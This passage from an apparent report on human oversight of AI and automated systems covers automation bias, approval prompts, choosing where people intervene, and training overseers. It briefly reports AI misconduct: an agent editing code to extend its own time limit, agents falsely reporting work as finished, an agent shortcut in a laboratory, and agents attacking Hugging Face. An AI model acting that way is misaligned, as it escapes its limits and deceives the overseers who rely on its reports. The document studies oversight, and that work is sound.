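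In a later experiment, experience gave better protection against an AI tool's errors. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists read 20 scans of brain arteries twice, with and without a commercial AI tool, at least four weeks apart. The tool raised at least one false alarm on half the scans. Without the tool, the three beginners were certain that there was no aneurysm at 63% of the wrongly flagged spots. With it, they were certain at only 23%, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The three very experienced readers were certain at 63% of the spots both times.

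Three readers are too few to prove that false alarms don't mislead experts, but the difference from the mammography experiment makes sense. The aneurysm tool marked a spot on an artery, where an expert could look and see a harmless loop. A suggested BI-RADS category is a conclusion about the whole image, which a radiologist can check only by repeating much of the judgement herself. Sánchez proposes a similar explanation, as an untested hypothesis, for why AI helps doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis.

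Readers may find it harder to catch a tool's miss than its false alarm, because a miss gives them no particular spot to inspect. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cases where the AI missed a cancer, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. These professionals, doing a task from their own job, made the same error of omission seen in the flight simulator. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Kim and colleagues noticed an attitude that could produce the same result. Many of their readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the tool to find nearly everything, and worried little about aneurysms it might miss.

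Even an overseer who sees the right answer may not act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents read breast images alongside AI risk estimates, some of which were wrong. When residents categorised a case correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate 19.4% of the time. A hospital that checked only the residents' categories would have missed these errors.

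Knowing about AI's weaknesses is not enough either. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those given language model advice that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. In another experiment Sánchez cites, physicians given the same wrong advice did about equally badly whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general habit of deferring to advice.

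Like the students in the flight simulator, doctors can perform better with an aid even if they are poor at catching its mistakes. In a Swedish trial with over 105,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest recent experiment on approval comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why Claude Code would stop asking by default and an automated classifier would instead review commands and block risky actions.

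A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew it as a coding study and knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not that it was about their approvals. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

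The testers rejected 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance did not change with session length.

The decline looks like a vigilance decrement, but it accounts for only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even near the start of a session. Dangerous prompts are also rare, and a person who has just approved ten safe commands has little reason to expect the next to be different. Some testers may not have understood the command. The experiment can't separate these causes because it measured only whether people caught the error. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized how late in a session the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, people who clicked through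 prompts quickly may be overrepresented among those who had already seen 50 prompts.

Anthropic's figures also show that the testers would have added little as a second line of defence. The automated check allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only 6 of these, or about 5%. Using both together would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to other workplaces. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was justifying a change to its product, and it reported the experiment in a company announcement. It also built the automated check and does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge whether the check was especially good at recognising commands of that kind. The testers had no project of their own to lose. Someone who approves deleting files in a test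 environment may be careless, or may have concluded that nothing there matters. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which would normally make people more careful.

The comparison is also incomplete because Anthropic doesn't report how often either side blocked safe commands. A check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. The experiment shows that the testers caught a very small share of the dangerous commands, but not which side did more good on balance.

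Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. This agrees with the experiment, but users who approve commands by hand may do different work from those who don't. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, though most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions during high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

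### What employers add

Employers and developers control the conditions that made people miss errors in these experiments. One is workload. The volunteers in the flight simulation monitored well when that was their only task but badly when they also had to steer and manage fuel, so an employer who adds oversight to an already full job should expect complacency. Another is the number of unnecessary checks. Anthropic says that approval prompts ask developers for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and each prompt about a harmless command lowers the proportion of prompts that are about dangerous ones.

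An employer can also make it hard to disagree with an AI tool. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because ignoring it could have legal consequences. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of such a finding, so the radiologist has to justify a contrary opinion. If a busy person can agree with the tool in one click but must write a defence to disagree, they will agree more often than the evidence warrants.

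Adding a second overseer or telling people to check more carefully may not reduce these errors. Skitka tested both with 144 students, who worked on the flight simulator alone or in pairs. A second crew member made no difference to errors of omission or commission. Telling students that they must verify the aid's output made no difference either, nor did displaying the word "Verify" next to each of its directives. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not reduce errors of omission.

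Several of these conditions can occur together. Suppose the hospital's head-CT tool has worked steadily for a year. The radiologist has a daily quota of reports, and department policy is to look at the tool's marks before the scan itself. She has been reading for seven hours when she opens an unmarked scan with a small bleed, taken on the new scanner. The quota discourages a second look, the tool's steady performance has made her check less, and few unmarked scans contain a bleed. If she misses the bleed, an inquiry could truthfully report that she had the image in front of her and failed to see it. But that report would leave out the quota, the reading order and the length of the shift, which her managers chose.

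### Signs that a manager can look for

A manager can't observe attention directly, but each failure tends to leave a different pattern in the records. The signs in the table follow from the experiments above. Other causes can produce some of them, so a sign is a reason to investigate but isn't proof by itself.

| Failure | Likely sign | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of omission | The overseer corrects the system's alerts but hardly ever reports something it missed; other people find those errors later | What she finds in similar cases without the system |
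| Errors of commission | She accepts wrong recommendations although the evidence against them was on her screen, or records the right finding and then acts on the system's advice | Her own judgement, recorded before she sees the recommendation |
| Complacency | She opens the original images or documents less often after months without trouble, or whenever her other work increases | Her checking when the system was new, after a visible failure, and on quiet days |
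| Vigilance decrement | She catches fewer errors, or decides faster, towards the end of a shift or a long series of prompts | Similar cases at the start of the shift and after a break |
| Low-prevalence effect | She catches common kinds of error but misses unusual ones, even when she is fresh | Her catch rate for the same kind of error when it appears more often |

Managers are most likely to notice a very high approval rate, but that rate alone doesn't show whether an overseer is checking carefully. If 98% of a system's decisions are correct, an excellent overseer will approve about 98% of them, and so may one who approves nearly everything and rejects the occasional case at random. Very short decision times are more informative, especially if the overseer could not have read the material in that time. But a missed error and a correct approval look the same in the log, so a manager can tell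 them apart only if someone has independently established the right answer for at least some cases.

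## Choosing the point at which the person acts

People's attention is limited, so an organisation should ask for it sparingly and while it can still change the outcome. An overseer can steer a system before it starts, approve its actions, watch it run or review its records afterwards. Most organisations will need more than one of these positions, because the same system takes many actions that hardly matter and a few that could do lasting damage. Choosing a position for each kind of action therefore makes more sense than choosing one for the whole system.

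### A selection procedure

The choice depends on how much time a person would have to step in, whether anyone can undo the system's action, how many such actions there are and how much harm an error would do. An organisation can work through these in order.

1. List the kinds of action the system can take and the worst plausible error in each.
2. Estimate how soon an error would do damage, and how long a person would need to notice it, understand it and stop it. If the person needs longer than the error does, watching will not help. Approval still can, provided the system can safely wait for an answer.
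3. Work out what it would take to undo the action. If the organisation can undo it cheaply and completely, the system can act first and a person can review it later. Otherwise the person should come before the action.
4. Multiply the number of actions by the minutes each check takes. If there are not enough people, reduce the number of checks instead of asking for faster ones.
5. Compare the cost of an error with the cost of waiting. Approval delays correct actions as well as wrong ones, and sometimes the delay is itself dangerous.
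6. If no position passes these tests for some kind of action, take that action away from the system.

Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its customer database. The agent reads records, edits a test copy, changes live records and emails customers. Reading a record takes a fraction of a second and nobody can recall a leaked one, so the company should limit in advance which records the agent can open. Mistakes in the test copy do almost no harm, so checking a sample each week is enough. A person can reverse most changes to live records from a backup, so the company might let the agent make them and have a person check them every evening. Nobody can unsend an email, so a person should approve emails before they go out. If the agent is sending the same message to 500 people, the person can approve the text and the list of recipients once.

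| Position | What speaks for it | What speaks against it | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Works at any speed and volume, and when nobody is watching | Prevents only failures that somebody foresaw; tight limits also block useful work | Actions the system never needs, and errors too fast for a person to stop |
| Human in the loop | Can stop an error before it does any harm | Delays every action; people look less closely when prompts are frequent and mostly harmless | A small number of costly or irreversible actions that can wait |
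| Human on the loop | Causes no delay; the person can respond to something nobody foresaw | The person must notice the problem in time, often after a long uneventful period | Actions that unfold slowly and that a person can halt safely |
| After-the-fact review | The reviewer has time to think, can check a sample and can see patterns | The first harm has already happened; impossible without good records | Numerous actions that are cheap to get wrong and easy to undo |

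Almost every sensible combination includes steering, because it takes none of the overseer's attention while the system runs. But the organisation should enforce limits through permissions that the system cannot change, so that they hold even if the system works against them. Passi and Singh recount a test of The AI Scientist, an agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments exceeded the researchers' time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

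### How many people each position needs

Managers often decide to have a person approve everything before working out how many people that takes. Suppose a group of agents takes 1,000 actions an hour and properly checking each one takes two minutes. Checking them all would take 2,000 minutes of work every hour, or about 33 people working without breaks. If people check only 5% of the actions, the work falls to 100 minutes, which needs fewer than two people. Alternatively, the agents could submit 50 plans an hour, each covering about 20 actions. Reviewing the plans at six minutes each would take five people.

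| What people check | Checks per hour | Minutes per check | Reviewers if nobody pauses | Reviewers if each checks for 45 minutes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,000 | 2 | 33.3 | 44.4 |
| 5% of actions | 50 | 2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Plans | 50 | 6 | 5.0 | 6.7 |

An organisation that has two reviewers check all 1,000 actions an hour gives them about seven seconds per check, whatever its policy requires.

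Average workload also doesn't show how long requests wait, because they arrive unevenly. With two reviewers for 50 requests an hour, the standard queueing model, which assumes random arrivals and reviews of widely varying length, gives an average wait of about four and a half minutes before review. A third reviewer cuts this to about half a minute. If an action can't safely wait four minutes, the organisation needs the third reviewer, even though that person would be idle nearly half the time.

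The calculation doesn't measure how many errors the reviewers will catch. If 2% of the 1,000 hourly actions are harmful errors, a random 5% sample will contain, on average, only one of the 20. Checking 5% makes sense as a safeguard only if fixed rules or screening software can pick out the dangerous actions. There may not be many of these. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, eight of the 1,000 actions would need approval because they were irreversible, and one person could check them in 16 minutes. The estimate comes from Anthropic's own model, which classified each action from its immediate context. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where undoing things is unusually easy.

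A person who reviews plans spends only about 18 seconds on each action that a plan covers. That can be enough if the errors that matter are visible in the plan, but the reviewer never sees an action that departs from it.

### Prompts and plans in ordinary use

Claude Code asks users to approve both single actions and plans. Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of the single actions and 39% of the plans. It takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely.

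People may reject plans more often than prompts without being more careful, though, because a plan contains more to object to. Suppose users object to 3% of individual actions, and their objections are independent. They would then object to at least one action in 39% of 16-action plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Users also reject plans as an ordinary way of revising them, and rejecting one to get a different page layout averts no harm. Neither percentage measures how often people catch dangerous actions. The experiment with 1,053 testers measured that for single prompts, and a similar experiment on plans would have to hide dangerous steps in them.

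Asking the user to approve a plan still has advantages. The user reviews it before the agent has done any work, so changing course takes little effort. They see the purpose and the steps together, whereas a request to run a single command may make little sense on its own. They also make one decision instead of being interrupted many times.

People also turn off frequent prompts when they can. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have used a mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. An employer that relies on approval prompts should therefore check how many its staff still receive.

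### Do experienced users monitor more actively?

People move from approving to watching as they get used to Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude Code starts until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have not given up oversight, and that the rise in interruptions indicates some form of active monitoring.

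The rise in interruptions may have a different explanation. Someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, because they can refuse at the next prompt. Suppose that people interrupt only when auto-approval is on, and that new and experienced users alike interrupt a quarter of those turns. New users, with 20% of their turns on auto-approval, would interrupt 5% of all their turns. Experienced users, with 40%, would interrupt 10%, close to the 9% that Anthropic observed. Real behaviour is surely messier, but interruptions could nearly double without anybody watching the agent more closely. Testing this explanation would require comparing new and experienced users within auto-approved sessions alone.

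Anthropic itself mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from a person. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some of the newcomers' apparent caution may only mean that they have not changed the settings yet.

The two groups also consist of different people. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its analysis in mid-February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users were probably unlike the typical newcomer from the start. The number of Claude Code users also doubled between January and mid-February, which may have changed what a typical newcomer was like. Following the same people from their first session would separate the effect of experience from these differences.

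Users also interrupt for mixed reasons. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is clearly oversight. In 17%, Claude Code was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". That is a reasonable description of four extra interruptions per hundred turns, even though the rate nearly doubled. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there was less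 to correct or because they were checking less.

The usage data are evidence against the idea that people who stop approving actions also stop supervising. But the data can't show that experienced users catch more errors, because nobody knows how many errors occurred in the 91% of turns that users did not interrupt.

Anthropic reports that 87% of the actions its customers' agents took on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people tend to be less involved in the tasks whose errors are hardest to foresee. For such tasks, an organisation has to plan in advance for a person to act at another point.

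### What developers say they check

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about the code that agents write and the actions agents take while writing it. An action such as reading a file of passwords can do harm that leaves no trace in the code. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A manager therefore can't assume that someone who checks finished work carefully also checks the steps that produced it.

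People were also not reliably more careful when the stakes were higher. The share of developers who often or very often approved actions without close review was highest for access to the internet and outside tools (36%) and lowest for files with passwords or other sensitive contents, but even there it was 21%. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Developers who use agents heavily may both hear of more problems and approve more, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. For six of the seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than their peers did.

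Wu and colleagues also asked how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. If an employer lets each developer decide, an agent's autonomy will apparently depend much more on the developer than on the kind of work. That is a reason for the employer to set the level of autonomy by policy, at least for actions that could harm others.

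These are self-reported habits from an unrepresentative sample. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions, excluding most of the others because the respondents had finished implausibly fast. Approving an action without close review can also be sensible when the action is harmless.

Interviews give a better idea of how people divide their effort. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from one large technology company. The developers worked hardest before and after the agent's run. Beforehand, they wrote standing instructions, blocked certain actions, drafted plans with the agent and split tasks into small pieces. Afterwards, they reviewed the code. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps partly because small tasks finished quickly. They also judged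 agents by indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. When they found a mistake midway, redirecting the agent could be unreliable, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

A year later, 57% of developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Agents may have been doing longer tasks by then. It is also easier for developers to agree that they watch an agent than to describe doing it, so the interviews may be closer to actual practice.

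The developers reviewed finished work more or less closely depending on where it would be used. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Both choices match the recommendations in the selection procedure, provided that nobody later puts the prototype into service without reviewing it.

Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. The fruit-fly laboratory case shows why this is risky, since only a review of the agent's steps revealed the shortcut. An organisation that approves plans also needs to check whether the agent followed them.

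Such a check can come partway through a run, when an error is easy to see and nothing yet depends on it. Passi and Singh describe one from the same laboratory. An agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of its movement. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the lines did not alternate, something had already gone wrong and the labels would be worthless. A person can make this check in seconds, without reading the agent's code.

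The same plot cannot reveal every mistake, however. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so if an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame. The legs on the plot still alternate and the program runs without an error. To catch the mistake, the laboratory would need a separate check that the files line up.

### Stops that the system initiates

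A system can also stop itself and ask for help. This suits a busy overseer, because she doesn't have to keep watching and the request shows her which case needs attention. Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic found that Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

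Some robotaxis get advice from remote staff in a similar way. When a car meets a blocked lane or confusing roadworks, it can send them its camera views and a request for guidance. They might confirm that the road is closed or suggest a route, but the car still does the steering and braking. This works over a slow connection because nobody has to take over the driving instantly.

Having a system ask a person for advice works only if the system can wait safely for the answer. A robotaxi that has stopped on a level crossing can't wait two minutes, as it could at the kerb. The organisation also needs enough staff for the busiest hour. If a power cut puts out traffic lights across a city, hundreds of cars may ask for advice at once, and a team sized for an average day will leave them blocking junctions. The organisation should therefore decide what the system does if nobody answers.

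The larger weakness is that a system asks for help only when it detects a problem. A robotaxi that mistakes a closed road for an open one keeps driving without asking. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said that agents often reported work as finished when parts were missing or broken, and an agent that has missed those faults would not detect a problem to ask about.

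Fixed triggers reduce dependence on the system's judgement. An organisation can require a stop before any change to a live system, when spending passes a limit, or after repeated failures. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval when its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Many developers seem to want triggers that match problems they have had. Of those who had intervened because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of other developers.

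### A veto with about a minute to use it

The American Patriot air defence system shows what happens when people have very little time to decide. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode (human in the loop), in which it cannot fire until an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode (human on the loop), in which it fires unless an operator halts it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where the objects on its radar are harder to tell apart.

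On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and fired in self-defence. Several other failures contributed, including one in the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly. According to an accident summary from Britain's Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the same delay could have killed them if a real missile had been approaching.

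After this incident, Hawley writes, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. They kept the launchers on standby, which let Patriot stay in automatic mode without engaging anything. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer in charge, the tactical director, ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the units were in automatic mode, making a launcher ready was enough to make it fire, and an interceptor destroyed a US Navy F-18.

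An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not terminated the engagement after launch. He had the power to do so, but he would have had to realise, while the interceptor was in flight, that his order had launched it and that the target was false. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. An approval step protects people only if the person giving the order understands what it will do. The second look failed because the order's effect depended on a mode that the director had either forgotten or did not know about.

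The two incidents killed three aircrew. The US Army Research Laboratory put the share of Patriot engagements that hit friendly aircraft at 18% and called it unacceptable. Yet the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged that Patriot succeeded in eight of its nine engagements of the enemy ballistic missiles it was deployed to stop, and probably in the ninth. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks and was poorly suited to a sky crowded with friendly aircraft.

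The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, but an added approval step can take too long. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more missiles came. The board also proposed better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft, which do not depend on a last-minute decision. These measures are a form of steering and should come first when time is this short.

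### Finding an error afterwards

After-the-fact review gives people time to think, but harm can continue until someone discovers it. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, seven days after the attack ended.

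An organisation can limit such delays by deciding how often someone reviews the results. If a fault produces one bad result every hour, a weekly review may find it only after 168 bad results, and a daily review after at most 24. Reviewing more often takes more work, so the interval should depend on how fast harm builds up. Serious actions may justify an immediate alert, while everything else waits for the scheduled review.

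The reviewer also needs a record of what the agent did. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions. The rest may be able to inspect the finished code, but would struggle to find out which files an agent had read or what it had sent elsewhere.

Finally, the review has to happen while the organisation can still undo the damage. If the company with the customer database keeps backups for seven days and reviews the agent's changes every two weeks, it will discover some mistakes only after the last good copy is gone. It should review changes more often, keep backups longer, or require approval before the agent makes a change.

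## Turning a passive monitor into an active one

An overseer in the right position can still spend her day passively agreeing with the system's output. Psychologists and designers have tried to prevent this by giving her active work, such as forming a judgement before she sees the system's output, taking over the task for a while, or searching for planted errors. In experiments, most of these remedies have made people check more or catch more errors. But the gains were usually partial, and nearly all the experiments ended within a few hours, so an employer can't be sure that a remedy will still work after a year.

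### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People who see a machine's recommendation before forming their own view tend to start from it and look for reasons to agree. If the overseer records her own answer before seeing the machine's, she can look again wherever the two disagree. Psychologists call this kind of design a "cognitive forcing function", which interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think before they go on.

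*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) analysed the answers of 199 people who were asked to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute. A simulated AI suggested an answer with an explanation, but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases. Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others had to decide before seeing it and could then revise their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The results of these three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

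| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers. But people with no AI still did much better on the same questions, and the designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

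Forcing also made almost no difference to accuracy across all questions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people who saw its suggestion at once chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time, compared with about 67% under forcing. That gap may be due to chance, but it is also what we would expect if people who thought more independently wrongly overrode the AI more often.

A newer experiment found a larger benefit, though with an AI that made no mistakes. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles that tempt most readers into a wrong answer. People without help got 33% right, and people who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%. A third group could answer alone before consulting ChatGPT, and ended with 67%.

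Only 38% of this group's unaided answers were right, close to the result for people without help. Most of the gain came after they turned to ChatGPT, which they consulted about twice as often as the people who had it from the start. Answering first apparently made people more willing to use a correct adviser. If the adviser had been wrong, that willingness might have lowered their scores, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether judging first helps an overseer catch errors.

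The method can also fail in professional judgements. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly with people who don't enjoy demanding thought. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* similarly reports that in Buçinca's work, people already inclined to reason things through benefited most. Participants also disliked the forcing designs. So a manager can't assume that judging first will help the least careful reviewers, who need it most.

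The main drawback is time, because the overseer has to do the task herself before she checks the machine. If she does this for every case, the organisation gains little from the machine. It makes more sense to reserve the method for a sample of cases and for decisions where an error would be very serious. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The sessions in the meal experiment took about 15 minutes, and a reviewer who has to enter her own answer every day for a year may learn to type a quick guess just to see the machine's answer.

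### Taking the work back for a while

Bainbridge suggested that operators run a plant by hand for a short period in each shift, mainly to keep up their skills. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether a period of manual work also makes people better monitors. Participants in a flight simulation tracked a target and managed fuel while software watched the engine gauges, over three half-hour sessions. After 40 minutes, the experimenters had some participants watch the gauges themselves for ten minutes, then switched the software back on. In one group everyone did this, and in another only those who had been missing too many of the software's failures did. In the control groups, the software watched the gauges throughout.

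All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, both groups that had taken over the gauges caught significantly more. The benefit outlasted the manual work, but the experiment ended 40 minutes later, so how long it lasts is unknown. The reason is also uncertain. Manual work may restore the habit of looking at the gauges, or it may only interrupt the impression that the software is taking care of them.

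Manual work can add errors if people do the task worse than the machine. In the earlier example, the system gets 2% of cases wrong, the staff alone get 3% wrong, and the overseer catches 60% of the system's errors. If the staff decide 1,000 of the 10,000 cases by hand, they make 30 errors, whereas the system and its overseer would have let through 8. To make up for the other 22, the manual work would have to raise the overseer's catch rate on the remaining cases, which contain 180 errors, from 60% to about 72%, before counting false overrides.

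An organisation can avoid this trade-off by having staff practise on past cases with known answers. This still takes their time, but their mistakes harm nobody. If the staff are better than the machine at some kinds of case, they should decide those themselves anyway.

A 90-minute experiment can't show whether regular practice preserves skills over the years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend regular practice to preserve skills, so that an organisation keeps people who understand the work well enough to oversee it. They go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Some of their evidence comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, and they may lose different skills from people who check a machine's work. The warning is plausible, but a study that follows overseers over time is still needed to test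 it.

### Meeting failures in training

Most training tells people that a machine can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested whether experiencing the failures works better than only hearing about them. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. All learned that the software could be wrong, but only half encountered wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers then measured how thoroughly participants checked each diagnosis by recording how much of the information needed to verify it they looked at.

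People who had encountered failures in training checked significantly more, but still not everything they needed to. When the software later gave a false diagnosis, the participants who accepted it tended to be those who had checked least, although some who checked too little avoided the error. The experiment was too small to reliably estimate how many wrong decisions the training would prevent.

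The result helps explain why warnings did so little for the students in Skitka's experiments. Being warned about a machine doesn't give people the experience of having trusted it and been wrong, as a failure in training does.

Such training costs little if the organisation keeps records of the system's real mistakes. The hospital could collect bleeds its head-CT tool missed and harmless calcifications it flagged as bleeds, and have each new radiologist read them alongside ordinary scans. The training should include both kinds of mistake, since a radiologist who has only practised on missed bleeds may be no better at recognising a false alarm. It should also include enough correct outputs that she doesn't learn to distrust the tool and override it when it is right.

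Bahner and colleagues measured the effect soon after the training. In ordinary work, complacency could return after months of correct outputs. Repeating the exercise after each system update would be sensible, because the update may also change the kinds of error the system makes. No experiment has established how often people need such a refresher.

### Fictional threats at the airport

An airport screener may work for years without seeing a bomb. If she missed one, she might never find out, so she learns almost nothing from her ordinary work about how well she searches. Airports address this with threat image projection, in which software inserts an image of a fictional gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, she sees a message confirming that she was right and that the threat was fictional. If she clears the bag, the message shows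 what she missed. She then checks the original X-ray image in case the bag also holds a real threat.

These fictional threats are meant to show screeners more threats and give them feedback they would otherwise lack. But the increase may be too small to matter. If one bag in 50 contains a fictional threat, screeners see threats in 2% of bags instead of almost none. In laboratory searches, people still miss a large share of targets when targets appear only 2% of the time. Putting fictional threats in half of all bags would probably make screeners more alert, but it would slow the queue almost to a stop.

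Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found a more practical schedule. Several attempts to make people more willing to report rare targets failed, but interrupting the search with brief retraining worked. During retraining, targets were common and people learned after each picture whether they had been right. They then stayed more willing to report targets when targets were rare again and the feedback stopped.

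This finding favours a short, concentrated practice session over spreading a few planted errors through the day. But it comes from laboratory searches, and airports can't easily confirm it with real threats because they encounter too few. A higher detection rate for fictional bombs may mean that screeners would find more real ones, or that they have learned to recognise the fictional ones.

People who become readier to report targets after this retraining will find more of them but also raise more false alarms. A false alarm at an airport means a few minutes of searching a bag, but a reviewer who doubts more correct benefit decisions can do real harm, because applicants wait longer for their money.

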